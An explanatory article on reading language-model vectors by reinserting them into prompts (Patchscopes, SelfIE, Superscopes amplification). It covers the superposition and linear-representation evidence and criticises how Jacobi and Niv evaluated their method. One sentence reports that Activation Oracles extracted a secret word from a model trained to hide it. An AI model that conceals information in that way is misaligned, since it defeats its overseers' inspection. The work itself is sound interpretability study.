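# Reading a language model's internal vectors by amplifying them and putting them back into the model

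## The parts of a language model that are read

A language model turns each piece of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and changes that vector step by step until it can use it to predict the next piece. People can't understand a vector by looking at its numbers, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, have developed several tools for translating vectors into something readable. One of these tools uses the model itself to do the translation.

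Suppose a model processes the words "Diana, Princess of Wales". At "Wales", one layer adds a vector to what the model has computed so far, and a researcher wants to know what that vector contributed, perhaps something about a country or a princess. Amplification multiplies the vector by a constant, such as ten. Reinsertion puts the product in place of the internal vector of one word in a new prompt, such as the X in "What is the meaning of X?", and the model's answer serves as a description of the original vector. Jacobi and Niv (2025) tried this case in *Superscopes*. The model described the unamplified vector as "Tesla, Car Company" and the amplified one as "Royalty Title of a Woman". How useful such an answer is depends partly on where the vector comes from and how the model stores information in it.

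### The residual stream and the MLP output

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", another of Jacobi and Niv's prompts, is "ppers". The model then looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, each embedding has 1,600 coordinates and the vocabulary contains 50,257 tokens.

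From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that version of GPT-2 and 96 in its successor GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block. Much interpretability work now describes this arrangement in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After any layer, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far, and a later block can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

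The attention block moves information between positions. At "Wales", it computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, uses them to mix vectors derived from those positions' residual streams, and adds a linear transformation of the mixture to the stream at "Wales". This is how "Diana" and "Princess" affect the vector there. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the stream's size. It can therefore use information from other positions only after attention has brought it there.

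Attention draws only on earlier text, so the last token of a name is the first place where the whole name is available. Jacobi and Niv read the last token for this reason, and because earlier studies suggest that models build their representation of a person or thing there.

Before each block, the model normalizes the copy of the stream that the block receives, leaving the stream itself unchanged. Normalization commonly subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because, up to a variable scaling, they can merge it into the neighbouring weights. That variable scaling matters for amplification because it removes most of a multiplier's effect on the length of a vector on its own.

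The value of the residual stream at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. Because the MLP's addition is the last thing that happens in a layer, the following identity holds exactly:

hidden state = residual stream before the MLP + MLP output

The hidden state is h = r + m, where m is the MLP output. Jacobi and Niv obtain r by subtracting m from h, which leaves a researcher with three vectors to read at each position and layer. Both r and h are running totals, while m is the change that one MLP made. In layer 20 of GPT-2, r already contains the embedding and the outputs of 39 blocks, and m is the output of the fortieth. No later layer receives m by itself, so it is an unusual vector to put in place of a word, even if its content is sensible.

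### Features as directions

When we ask what m contributes, we assume that its numbers break down into meaningful parts. The usual assumption is that each property the model represents, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, and that the further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation vector as a sum in which each active feature contributes its value times its direction. The vector must be a linear function of the feature values, but those values may depend on the text in complicated ways.

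A small example shows how this works. Let a be a direction for "royal title" and b a direction for "place in Britain", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, and let

v = 5a + 0.5b

The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Here it gives v·a = 5 and v·b = 0.5, the amounts of a and b in v. The length of v is about 5.02, nearly all of it due to a, so a description of v could easily mention the title and miss the place. Jacobi and Niv attribute failed readings to features that are too weak for the model to express, but multiplying all of v increases the 5 and the 0.5 by the same factor.

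A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of English presumably needs to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more properties by using directions that are almost at right angles. This causes interference between the properties. Suppose that a and b in the example have a dot product of 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Measuring b in the same vector now gives 5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.0, so half of the reading comes from the royal title.

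*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the general formula. A linear measurement of feature i returns the sum, over all features j, of the value of j times the dot product between the measuring direction for i and the storage direction of j. These two directions can differ even for the same feature. With just two features, one can measure b along a direction at right angles to a, scaled so that its dot product with b is 1, and get the correct 0.5 even though a and b overlap. Interference becomes harder to avoid this way as the number of features grows. But if at most k features are active at once, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one linearly within a fixed error, so m can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The theorem establishes what is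 possible, but not how many features any trained model stores.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) showed on a very small scale that networks will learn superposition. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored additional ones at oblique angles. Five directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, where a feature with value 1 produces a reading of 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. The network's output function sets negative readings to zero, and a learned negative offset can suppress the small positive ones. Rarely active features seldom interfere with each other because they are seldom active at the same time. Elhage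 and colleagues call it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

Interference may also affect what later layers do with a vector. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that when the features of two layers overlap, the connections between them include spurious ones. They trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points and found that the useful connections matched across each pair, while the spurious ones did not. They advise low confidence in all of this. If large models have such connections too, a reinserted vector could activate features unrelated to its content, and the model would then describe something the vector does not represent.

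### How well the directions view holds up

The oldest support for the idea that concepts are directions comes from word vectors. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender were a direction in the vector space. Analogies of this kind work less reliably than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

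Sparse autoencoders supply evidence from inside modern models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained on a model's activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form given by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, an encoder turns an activation x into a list of coefficients c, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

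c = ReLU(E(x − d) + e)

x̂ = Dc + d

E and D are learned matrices, d and e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list c has far more entries than x has coordinates. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. The columns of D are the decoder directions. If an SAE had learned a and b from the example above, they would be two columns of D, and the SAE would describe v with two nonzero coefficients, 5 and 0.5. A decoder direction has as many coordinates as the activations the SAE was trained on, so a researcher can insert a direction from an SAE trained on the residual stream into a prompt just like a hidden state.

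Many of these learned directions have a recognizable meaning. Lee and colleagues cite one in the small model Pythia-70M that activates on words beginning with "w", and a well-known one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The second also passed a causal test, in which Anthropic's researchers increased its activation and the model's output turned to the bridge. Steering means adding a scaled direction to the residual stream during generation to change the output, and its successes are probably the best evidence that models use at least some directions in their computation. A dictionary alone would not show this, because SAE training can produce directions that the model doesn't use.

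*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites the suggestion that the normalization in a model's architecture favors storing features as directions, because rescaling a vector changes its length but not its direction.

This view fails in some cases. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, so the day is an angle in a plane and no single direction stands for "later in the week". Several models arrange the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they distinguished the player's own pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Some relations appear to be linear only when the two things often occur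 together in the training data. Lee and colleagues report a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives.

For these reasons, the linear representation hypothesis remains unproven. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version, that all features are directions, "almost certainly false" for language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Lee and colleagues consider the weak version, that some features are directions, close to unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. They prefer to test one feature at a time, specifying the model, layer and data.

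Reinsertion does not need the hypothesis, since one can put any vector in place of a word and see what the model writes. Amplification depends on it more, because multiplying a vector changes only the strength of its content if that content lies in the vector's direction. Multiplication changes the content itself if length also carries information, as it does in some networks. Lee and colleagues list a study of recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer, that found token position stored in concentric layers around the origin.

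### The logit lens

A simpler way to read an intermediate vector reuses the last step of the model. After the final layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

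p = softmax(N(h) · U)

where N is the final normalization. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), introduced the method with GPT-2, where it converts 1,600 numbers into 50,257 probabilities at any of the 48 layers. One of the test passages came from the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. At the point where the text reads "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess in some intermediate layers was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", before later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". The early guess was wrong, but it was a reasonable way to complete the word.

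According to the post, this works because of the residual stream. Each layer adds to the vector it received, so there is little pressure to change the coordinate system between layers, and a matrix made for the end of the network still gives intelligible results in the middle. The same property lets a researcher apply U to a single contribution, such as one MLP output, to see which tokens it promotes. Van Duijn and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. For the MLP output at "Wales", it would return a ranking of tokens that might follow the name, but not a description of what the MLP added there. Reinsertion gets that description from the model's own answer to a second prompt.

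## Inserting an internal vector into a new prompt

Reinsertion takes two runs of a model. The first produces the vector we want to read, and the second produces a description of it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general notation for this procedure that also covers several older methods.

### The procedure and its notation

Suppose we want to know what a model has made of the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" by its sixth layer.

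1. Run the model M on the source prompt S, which here is just the name.
2. Record the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position i. Here that means layer 6 and the token "Wales".
3. Apply a map f to the vector. In the plain method f changes nothing, but it can also multiply the vector by an amplifier α or be a small trained adapter, as in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*.
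4. Run a model M\* on the target prompt T up to layer ℓ\*.
5. Replace the vector at position i\*, where the placeholder stands, with f(h).
6. Let the remaining layers finish, and generate text as usual.

In symbols, step 5 is

h̄(ℓ\*, i\*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

where the bar marks vectors that belong to the target run. Four items (S, i, M, ℓ) identify the vector, and five more (T, i\*, f, M\*, ℓ\*) specify how to read it. M\* is usually the same model as M. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also inserted vectors from the 7-billion-parameter version of the chat model Vicuna into the 13-billion-parameter version, and the larger model generally gave better descriptions.

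The target run never processes the source prompt, so any information it has from that prompt must come through the one inserted vector. But the layers after ℓ\* can add knowledge of their own, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the model can decode certain information from the vector with the help of its later layers, not that the vector holds all of it.

The logit lens is a special case of this procedure in which M\* is the same model as M, f leaves the vector unchanged, ℓ\* is the last layer, and i\* is the last position. No layers remain after the replacement, so the model only applies its final normalization and output matrix to h, and the target prompt has no effect on the prediction. The tuned lens is a variant with the same settings, except that f multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds an offset, both trained to turn a vector from layer ℓ into the corresponding one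 from the last layer.

With a lower ℓ\*, the model's own later layers can do that conversion. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this with a target prompt that demonstrates copying by listing random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, and ends with the placeholder. They inserted each vector at the layer it came from and checked whether the model's top prediction matched its final prediction in the source run. On four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this worked better than both lenses from layer 10 upward, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens.

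### Speaking Probes, Patchscopes and SelfIE

Researchers had replaced vectors inside models for years, mostly to find out which layers and positions matter for a given output. *Speaking Probes* (Dar, 2023) is an early example of doing this to get a description of the inserted vector. According to Jacobi and Niv, Dar inserted feed-forward keys, which are part of the model's weights. A key is the list of weights that one neuron in an MLP block applies to its input. It has as many coordinates as the residual stream, so it can take the place of a word's vector. A key is the same for every text, so this version needs no source prompt.

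Two groups then applied the idea to hidden states at about the same time. *Patchscopes* appeared in January 2024, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), which describes *Patchscopes* as concurrent work, followed two months later. Chen, Vondrick and Mao reasoned that because a chat model can summarize a passage in its prompt, it might also summarize a hidden state inserted in the passage's place. In their standard target prompt, the user's message is only a placeholder repeated five times, and the model's reply begins with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They insert the same vector at all five positions.

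Many of Chen and colleagues' results are single examples, but one experiment can be checked against known answers. It uses text adventures generated by a program called TextWorld. In one sample, the player is in a bedroom with a closed wooden door and tries to open a trunk. The text never describes the door as open. They ran Llama 2 70B Chat on such texts, recorded the hidden state at the last mention of an object, and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to choose between two descriptions of the object, such as "closed" and "open". They balanced the data so that a trained classifier could not infer the answer from the object alone or the text alone.

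Accuracy on 3,400 test samples was between 60 and 80%, and was higher for vectors from later layers. This was about as good as a linear classifier trained on 100 labelled samples. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so accuracy near 60% is weak evidence, but accuracy near 80% shows that the hidden state contains information about the object's condition and that the model can use it. The test provides less evidence about free descriptions, where the model has no options to choose from.

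Smaller versions of the model did worse, largely because they didn't follow the instruction. The 7B version answered outside the two options in 27% of cases, the 13B version in 18%, and the 70B version in 4%. When Chen and colleagues left those answers out, all three had similar accuracy. A reading can therefore fail because the model has difficulty with the target prompt, even when the vector contains the information.

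Free descriptions have another problem, which is that models keep writing. If a reading comes out as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may contain only "Mount Everest", and the rest may be an ordinary continuation of those words. Chen and colleagues give each token t of the description a relevancy score:

score(t) = P(t | vector inserted) − P(t | placeholder left as it was)

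Both probabilities are conditional on the target prompt and the words generated so far. If the model has written "Mount Everest is a popular tourist" and the next word, "attraction", is just as likely without the vector as with it, that word's score is near zero.

Later projects trained models for this task instead of relying on a prompt. *LatentQA* fine-tuned a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* also trained models to answer questions about activations, and the researchers used one to extract a secret word from a model they had trained to hint at the word without saying it.

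### Which token and layer to record

For a name, researchers usually choose the last token, where attention combines information from the whole name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues followed this process layer by layer in Vicuna 13B, using the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a dataset of questions about people, places and works. For each subject, they recorded the hidden state at the last token after each of the first ten layers. The target prompt contained three examples of names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) and ended with "x" as the placeholder. They inserted each vector at the layer it came from.

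The descriptions of two names changed as follows:

| Layer | "Diana, Princess of Wales" | "Paris Hilton" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a country in the United Kingdom | a type of pasta |
| 2 | a country in the United Kingdom | a hospitality company |
| 3 | a country in Europe | a hotel chain |
| 4 | a title of queens | a hotel and resort company |
| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife | a socialite and television personality |
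| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her husband | a socialite and television personality |

In layer 1, the vector at "Wales" represents little more than the word itself. It includes "Princess" by layer 4 and "Diana" by layer 6. The reference to pasta comes from "ton", the last token of "Hilton", which the model completed as "tony" and seems to have interpreted as a kind of rigatoni. In another model, Pythia 12B, the descriptions of "Alexander the Great" changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and Wall Street, then to the ancient ruler in layer 5.

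The target prompt mentions none of these people. When "Diana" appears in layer 6 but not in layer 1, the difference must come from either the vector or the layer where it was inserted. The orderly sequence of words suggests that it comes from the vector. Once the model had identified her, it may well have supplied her dates from what it learned in training.

To measure this over all 400 names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared each description with Wikipedia's using RougeL, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The score rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for the rare names, which the model presumably knows less about.

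The fall after layer 5 could come from inserting the vector at a later layer, rather than from the model losing the name again, because the source and target layers moved together in this experiment. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, instead inserted vectors from all 40 layers of a model into its first layer. They scored the descriptions with a second language model and found that the name was typically resolved in the first 20 layers.

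Properties of the current word are harder to extract from very late source layers, because the hidden state there is turning into a prediction of the next token. For studying how the model represents a name, a sensible starting point is the hidden state at the name's last token in an early or middle layer.

### Where to insert the vector

Most of the evidence favors inserting the vector at an early layer, although the layer the vector came from is a natural target, since the layers after it normally receive vectors of that kind. Chen and colleagues insert at layer 3 by default. When they repeated the TextWorld experiment with other target layers, accuracy was generally higher below layer 20 than above it. They suggest that after a late insertion, too few layers remain to carry the information from the placeholder to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

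Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked for specific facts. They recorded the vector at the last token of a subject, such as "States" in "United States", from passages of Wikipedia text and inserted it into prompts like "The largest city in x". In the model GPT-J, the method succeeded most often when the source and target layers were both early or middle layers. In the same experiment, it clearly beat trained linear classifiers on six of twelve tasks. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, the method was right 48% of the time and the classifier 5%. But they counted a case as correct if inserting the vector at any target layer produced the right answer within 20 tokens, so the method had one attempt per layer while the classifier had only one guess.

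Chen and colleagues hypothesize that layer 3 can use a vector from layer 20 because the layers share a residual stream. This is similar to nostalgebraist's explanation of the logit lens.

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, a team in the research training program MATS applied reinsertion to decoder directions from sparse autoencoders at layers 6 and 12, among others, of the small model Gemma 2B. The team inserted the directions at layer 2 and reported that layer 0 or the input embedding also works. Hussein and colleagues recommend trying the original layer first, and an earlier one for open-ended descriptions.

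These layer numbers are not directly comparable. In SelfIE, layer 0 is the embedding, before any attention or MLP block has run. In the explanation by Hussein and colleagues, layer 0 is the output of the first transformer layer.

### What the target prompt asks for

A prompt for one fact, such as "The largest city in x", gives answers that are easy to check, but we must know in advance what to look for. A prompt with example descriptions sets the form of the answer but not its topic. The example prompt with Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung suits names, but would probably push the model to describe a grammatical feature as if it were a country or a company.

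The MATS team used a more general question, `What is the meaning of the word "X"?`, and started the model's reply with `The meaning of the word "X" is` and an opening quotation mark, so the model has to continue with a definition instead of beginning with a greeting or a refusal. The team replaced the vector at the positions where X occurs.

This prompt works poorly for features that respond to spelling. One feature in Gemma 2B activates only on words that start with "Char". When asked for the feature's meaning, the model gave definitions such as "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and something "beautiful, pleasant, or charming". Each definition fits some word with those letters, but a reader couldn't infer from them that the feature responds to "Char".

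The team therefore added a second prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. The reply already contains the first three repetitions, each with the vector in place of X, and the model fills in the fourth. This had some success in getting the model to output the token itself. Failures were also easier to spot, because the model usually wrote a blank or copied the word "repeat" from the instruction, whereas a failed answer to the question about meaning still reads like a dictionary entry.

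Repetition can yield a token but not an explanation of it, and many features don't correspond to a single token. It makes sense to run both prompts and compare the results.

### The placeholder

The replacement changes the placeholder's vector from layer ℓ\* onward but not in the layers below. In those lower layers, attention can carry information from the original placeholder to every later token, including the tokens that the model generates. Some information about the letter "x" can therefore reach the answer despite the replacement. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

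The placeholder x in the new prompt can affect the reading. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B stopped describing the socialite at layer 7 and wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". At layer 10 it wrote "x is a placeholder". For "James Bond" at layer 10, it combined the placeholder with the entity, describing a variable that represents the number of the film in the James Bond series. Each vector was inserted at the layer it came from, so the x stayed visible for more layers when the vector came from a later one. The paper suggests that this explains why RougeL scores fall after layer 5, but it had not yet measured how much of the fall this accounts for.

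A reader who tried the MATS team's prompt reported the same problem in a comment on the post. As the amplifier increased, the descriptions drifted toward characters and letters, and the commenter concluded that the model was describing X as a letter of the alphabet. The commenter looked through Gemma's vocabulary for a more neutral placeholder and chose the special token for unknown text. It has no meaning of its own that could affect the description, and it seemed appropriate for a question about something unidentified.

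The commenter also shortened the prompt after noticing that replacing "word" with "concept" or "number" slightly changed the descriptions. With both changes, the results for four features looked clearer, and the "Char" feature gave the exact token about 80% of the time. These results are one person's impression of a few features. The published samples contain "char", but one defines it as an adjective meaning "a quantity of something", so the new placeholder helped with the spelling more than with the meaning.

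Another way to limit contamination is to put the placeholder late in the target prompt, as Hussein and colleagues advise, so that fewer tokens after it can pick up its original meaning. Inserting the vector at an earlier layer also helps, because fewer layers then process the original placeholder. If we replace the input embedding, no layer processes the placeholder, so its identity should not matter.

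### A minimal implementation

The following pseudocode carries out one reading. Layer 0 is the embedding, and `slots` lists the positions of the placeholder in the target prompt.

```
function read(source, i, l, target, slots, l_star, f, n):
    s = embed(tokenize(source))
    for k = 1 to l:
        s = layer[k](s)
    v = f(s[i])                      # plain reinsertion: f(v) = v

    tokens = tokenize(target)
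    answer = []
    repeat n times:
        s = embed(tokens)
        if l_star == 0: s[slots] = v
        for k = 1 to L:
            s = layer[k](s)
            if k == l_star: s[slots] = v
        next = argmax(output_matrix(final_norm(s[last])))
        append next to tokens and to answer
    return answer as text
```

The function returns the logit lens's top token when `l_star` is L, the last position is the only slot, and n is 1.

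Libraries such as NNsight and TransformerLens let a user read or overwrite a vector while the model runs, so the user doesn't need to write the loop over layers. The MATS team estimates that an implementation takes a few minutes. The token positions are worth checking, because many tokenizers add a token at the start of the text or merge a letter with the space before it.

The pseudocode reprocesses the whole prompt for every new token and replaces the vector each time. Most software stores the results for earlier positions and processes only the newest token. With such software, the replacement should happen once, when the model first processes the target prompt, because the stored results already reflect it. Repeating it later would either cause an error or overwrite the vector of a generated token.

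## Amplifying MLP outputs and hidden states

Plain reinsertion works reasonably well on hidden states. Jacobi and Niv wanted to use it on MLP outputs too, because the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks make up most of a hidden state's value. But the model's descriptions of MLP outputs were almost always wrong. They proposed an explanation and tried to fix the problem by amplifying the vector.

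### A readable sum with an unreadable part

As before, r is the residual stream before the MLP, m is the MLP output, and h = r + m is the hidden state, here all taken at the last token of a name in the same layer. Jacobi and Niv report that the model describes both r and h sensibly, but that its description of h takes much more of the name into account. The two vectors differ only by m, so m must have caused the change. Yet when Jacobi and Niv inserted m by itself, the description had nothing to do with the name; at "Wales", for example, the model described a car company.

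Their hypothesis is that the features in m are too weak for the model to treat them as significant. They therefore multiply the vector before inserting it:

m⁺ = α · m

They also amplify hidden states that the model describes wrongly, inserting α · h. Unlike an SAE or an adapter, amplification needs no training.

For the Diana example, the paper summarizes the result as "Wales" + "Royalty Title of a Woman" = "British Princess". The vectors add exactly (r + m = h), but the descriptions add more loosely, because "Royalty Title of a Woman" came from the amplified vector αm, while the model adds only m to the residual stream.

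The hypothesis doesn't specify what the features are too weak compared to. A likely candidate is the size of the vectors that the model normally has at the placeholder's position. It can't be the other features in m, because the constant multiplies those by the same factor. There is also a rival explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that inserting an outside vector can push the model's activations out of their normal range, which can degrade the description or lose important parts of the content. This could happen to an MLP output no matter how strong its features are.

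The MLP output m can also change a description without containing anything the model could describe. Using the earlier directions a for "royal title" and b for "place in Britain", suppose r = 5a + 4b and m = −3b. Then h = 5a + b. A description of h would probably focus on the title, although m contains nothing about royalty. Multiplying m by ten gives −30b, which the model still couldn't describe. So when an amplified MLP output still yields nonsense, the amplifier isn't necessarily too small.

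### The worked cases

To decide where to amplify, Jacobi and Niv first apply the plain method to the hidden states and find the earliest layer, ℓc, at which the description identifies the person or work. They then take the MLP output from the layer before it, ℓc − 1, and multiply it by 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and by some values in between. In their experiments, they inserted vectors both at layer 0 and at the layer the vector came from. For hidden states, they also start at ℓc − 1 but then work backwards through the layers, and they try a wider range of amplifiers because success depends on a more precise value.

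Their published examples are as follows.

| Name and token | Vector | Layer | Low or no amplification | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana, Princess of Wales ("Wales") | MLP output | not stated | "Tesla, Car Company" | "Royalty Title of a Woman" (α not stated) |
| Red Hot Chili Peppers ("ppers") | MLP output | 5 | "Chemical Compound" (α = 3) | "Rock band" (α = 9), "Band from California" (α = 12) |
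| Saturday Night Live ("Live") | MLP output | 2 | a shortened form of a word beginning "privile" | "A live television variety show" (α = 15) |
| Back to the Future ("Future") | MLP output | 1 | "Time period after the present" | "1985 film, Mart" (α = 9) |
| Alexander the Great ("Great") | hidden state | 4 | "Barack Obama: 44th President" | "Ancient Greek king" (α = 3) |
| Alexander the Great ("Great") | hidden state | 5 | "Barack Obama: American politician" | "Ancient Greek king of Macedon" (α = 3) |

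The "Saturday Night Live" example shows the pattern they were looking for. At layer 2, the plain description of the hidden state was about Live Aid, which it called a charity single. At layer 3, it was "American sketch comedy and variety show". The amplified MLP output from layer 2 was described as a television variety show, one layer before the hidden state was. If that description really came from the MLP output, the information was already in the layer 2 hidden state, which contains the MLP output, and the plain description missed it. The amplifier was 15, the largest on their list, so a larger one might have worked better or ruined the description.

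For "Back to the Future", the unamplified reading was "Time period after the present". This is a good definition of the word "future", but Jacobi and Niv mark it as incorrect because it doesn't refer to the film. At an amplifier of 9, the model gave the right year and then broke off at "Mart", which they take to be the start of "Marty McFly", the main character's name. The plain reading of the hidden state at that layer was "Ahead of one's time", but at layer 2 the plain reading identified a science fiction film trilogy.

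They show descriptions at several values of the amplifier α for only one example, "Red Hot Chili Peppers", and interpret them as a steady increase in meaning. The change from a chemical compound to a rock band is certainly an improvement. The change to "Band from California" is less clearly one, since it adds a place but drops the word "rock". Three points from one vector can't establish that descriptions become richer as α grows, and they themselves warn that too high a value may distort the vector.

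Unlike an MLP output, the vector in the Alexander example is a hidden state, which is what a layer normally receives. Amplification may help with an MLP output because the output is too short to stand in for a hidden state, but that explanation doesn't apply to a hidden state inserted at its own layer. The unamplified readings are also odd, because neither "Alexander" nor "Great" suggests Barack Obama. The model may have defaulted to a famous person because it could extract little information from the vector. In the experiment with Pythia 12B, the early descriptions of the same name were also wrong, but two of them contained the word "Great". Tripling the hidden state at layer 5 produced the phrase that the plain method found at layer 6.

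Some of these readings seem too specific to be lucky guesses, but they might come from the last token alone. A model that receives only something like "Future" may well connect it with the 1985 film, and "the Great" is closely associated with Alexander. Two of the examples are harder to explain this way. Many words end in "ppers", so "Rock band" probably required information from the earlier tokens. The best-known title connected with Wales is Prince of Wales, so the mention of a woman suggests that the vector contained information from "Princess" or "Diana".

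One could test this by recording the MLP output at "Future" in an unrelated sentence, such as "Nobody can predict the Future", and applying the same amplifiers. If the model still described the film, we couldn't use the original reading to infer what the MLP had learned from "Back to the". Jacobi and Niv don't report such a control. This could happen because the model's associations can override what a vector contains. In an example from *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a hidden state for "broccoli" encodes the color purple from its context, but the model still describes the broccoli as green. On a dataset built around such associations, faithfulness fell by 18.84% on average.

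### The test on more prompts

Jacobi and Niv also ran a test on a larger set of prompts. For each prompt they read the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 7 with the listed amplifiers, treating α = 1 as the plain method. They scored the outputs automatically with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors with similar directions. The score is the cosine similarity of two such vectors u and w:

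cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

The score equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A reading counted as successful if the score was above 0.3.

They graph the number of successes at each layer. In the text, they call the results "significantly superior" to the plain method's, but give no success rates or statistical test there.

The text also leaves out three details needed to interpret the graph. It doesn't name the language model, and the results of reinsertion vary a great deal between models. Layer 7 would be less than a fifth of the way through a 40-layer model like the one Hussein and colleagues read, but it could be more than halfway through a small model. It doesn't give the number of prompts either, so a large gap between the two methods could come from a handful of names. Finally, it doesn't specify what the output is compared with. Ghandeharioun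 and colleagues compared their descriptions with Wikipedia's, and Jacobi and Niv may have done something similar or used the source prompt itself.

The last detail matters most for the threshold, because if the comparison text is just the name, a description can score well by repeating a word or an idea from it. "A live television variety show" shares a word with "Saturday Night Live", but so does the incorrect description about Live Aid. "Time period after the present" is close in meaning to "Future" and might pass, although the table marks it as incorrect. Comparing outputs with a full description of the show or film would reduce this problem, though a threshold of 0.3 could still let through loosely related texts.

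Jacobi and Niv chose the threshold of 0.3 based on their experiments. They say that other thresholds can give similar results, but show no comparison. If they chose it by looking at the same outputs they then counted, it may fit those outputs better than new ones. A better procedure would be to have people judge a separate sample of descriptions, set the threshold on that sample, and then keep it fixed.

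### Why the comparison favors amplification

The plain method tries each vector once, with a single amplifier, while Superscopes tries it at least five times, with amplifiers of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. The graph treats Superscopes as a single method, which apparently means that a success with any of those amplifiers counts. If so, Superscopes would win more often even if amplification only varied the output, because each extra attempt is another chance to cross the threshold.

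Ghandeharioun and colleagues' test of specific facts had the same problem, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes such scoring as general practice with the plain method. In that paper's tests, neither of the two methods for describing activations did better than a baseline without access to the activations. Those tests don't include amplification, but they show that a correct answer can come from the describing model's existing knowledge, which can easily happen with famous names.

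The comparison would be fairer if the plain method got the same number of attempts. The researcher could sample six answers at α = 1, or rephrase the target prompt six times, and count a success if any answer passes. A second comparison could insert random vectors scaled to the same lengths, to show how often an amplified vector with no relevant content passes the test.

The comparison for hidden states is biased in a simpler way. Jacobi and Niv define success as a correct reading from a layer before ℓc, the first layer where the plain method succeeds. The plain method therefore can't succeed by this definition, and amplification can only tie or win. Jacobi and Niv also don't report how amplification affects hidden states from ℓc onward, where the plain description is already correct. If multiplying by 3 often spoiled those descriptions, a user who doesn't know the right answer in advance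 would have no reason to prefer the amplified reading.

The same choice affects the MLP examples. At ℓc − 1, the plain reading of the hidden state has failed by definition, and the examples come from prompts where an amplified reading then succeeded. Jacobi and Niv describe this as a search for cases that demonstrate the effect. Such examples can show that amplification sometimes works, but only the larger test can show how often. That test covers only layers 1 to 7, so it gives no support for late layers. The main evidence there is the Diana example on the first page, which comes from what Jacobi and Niv call "an advanced layer".

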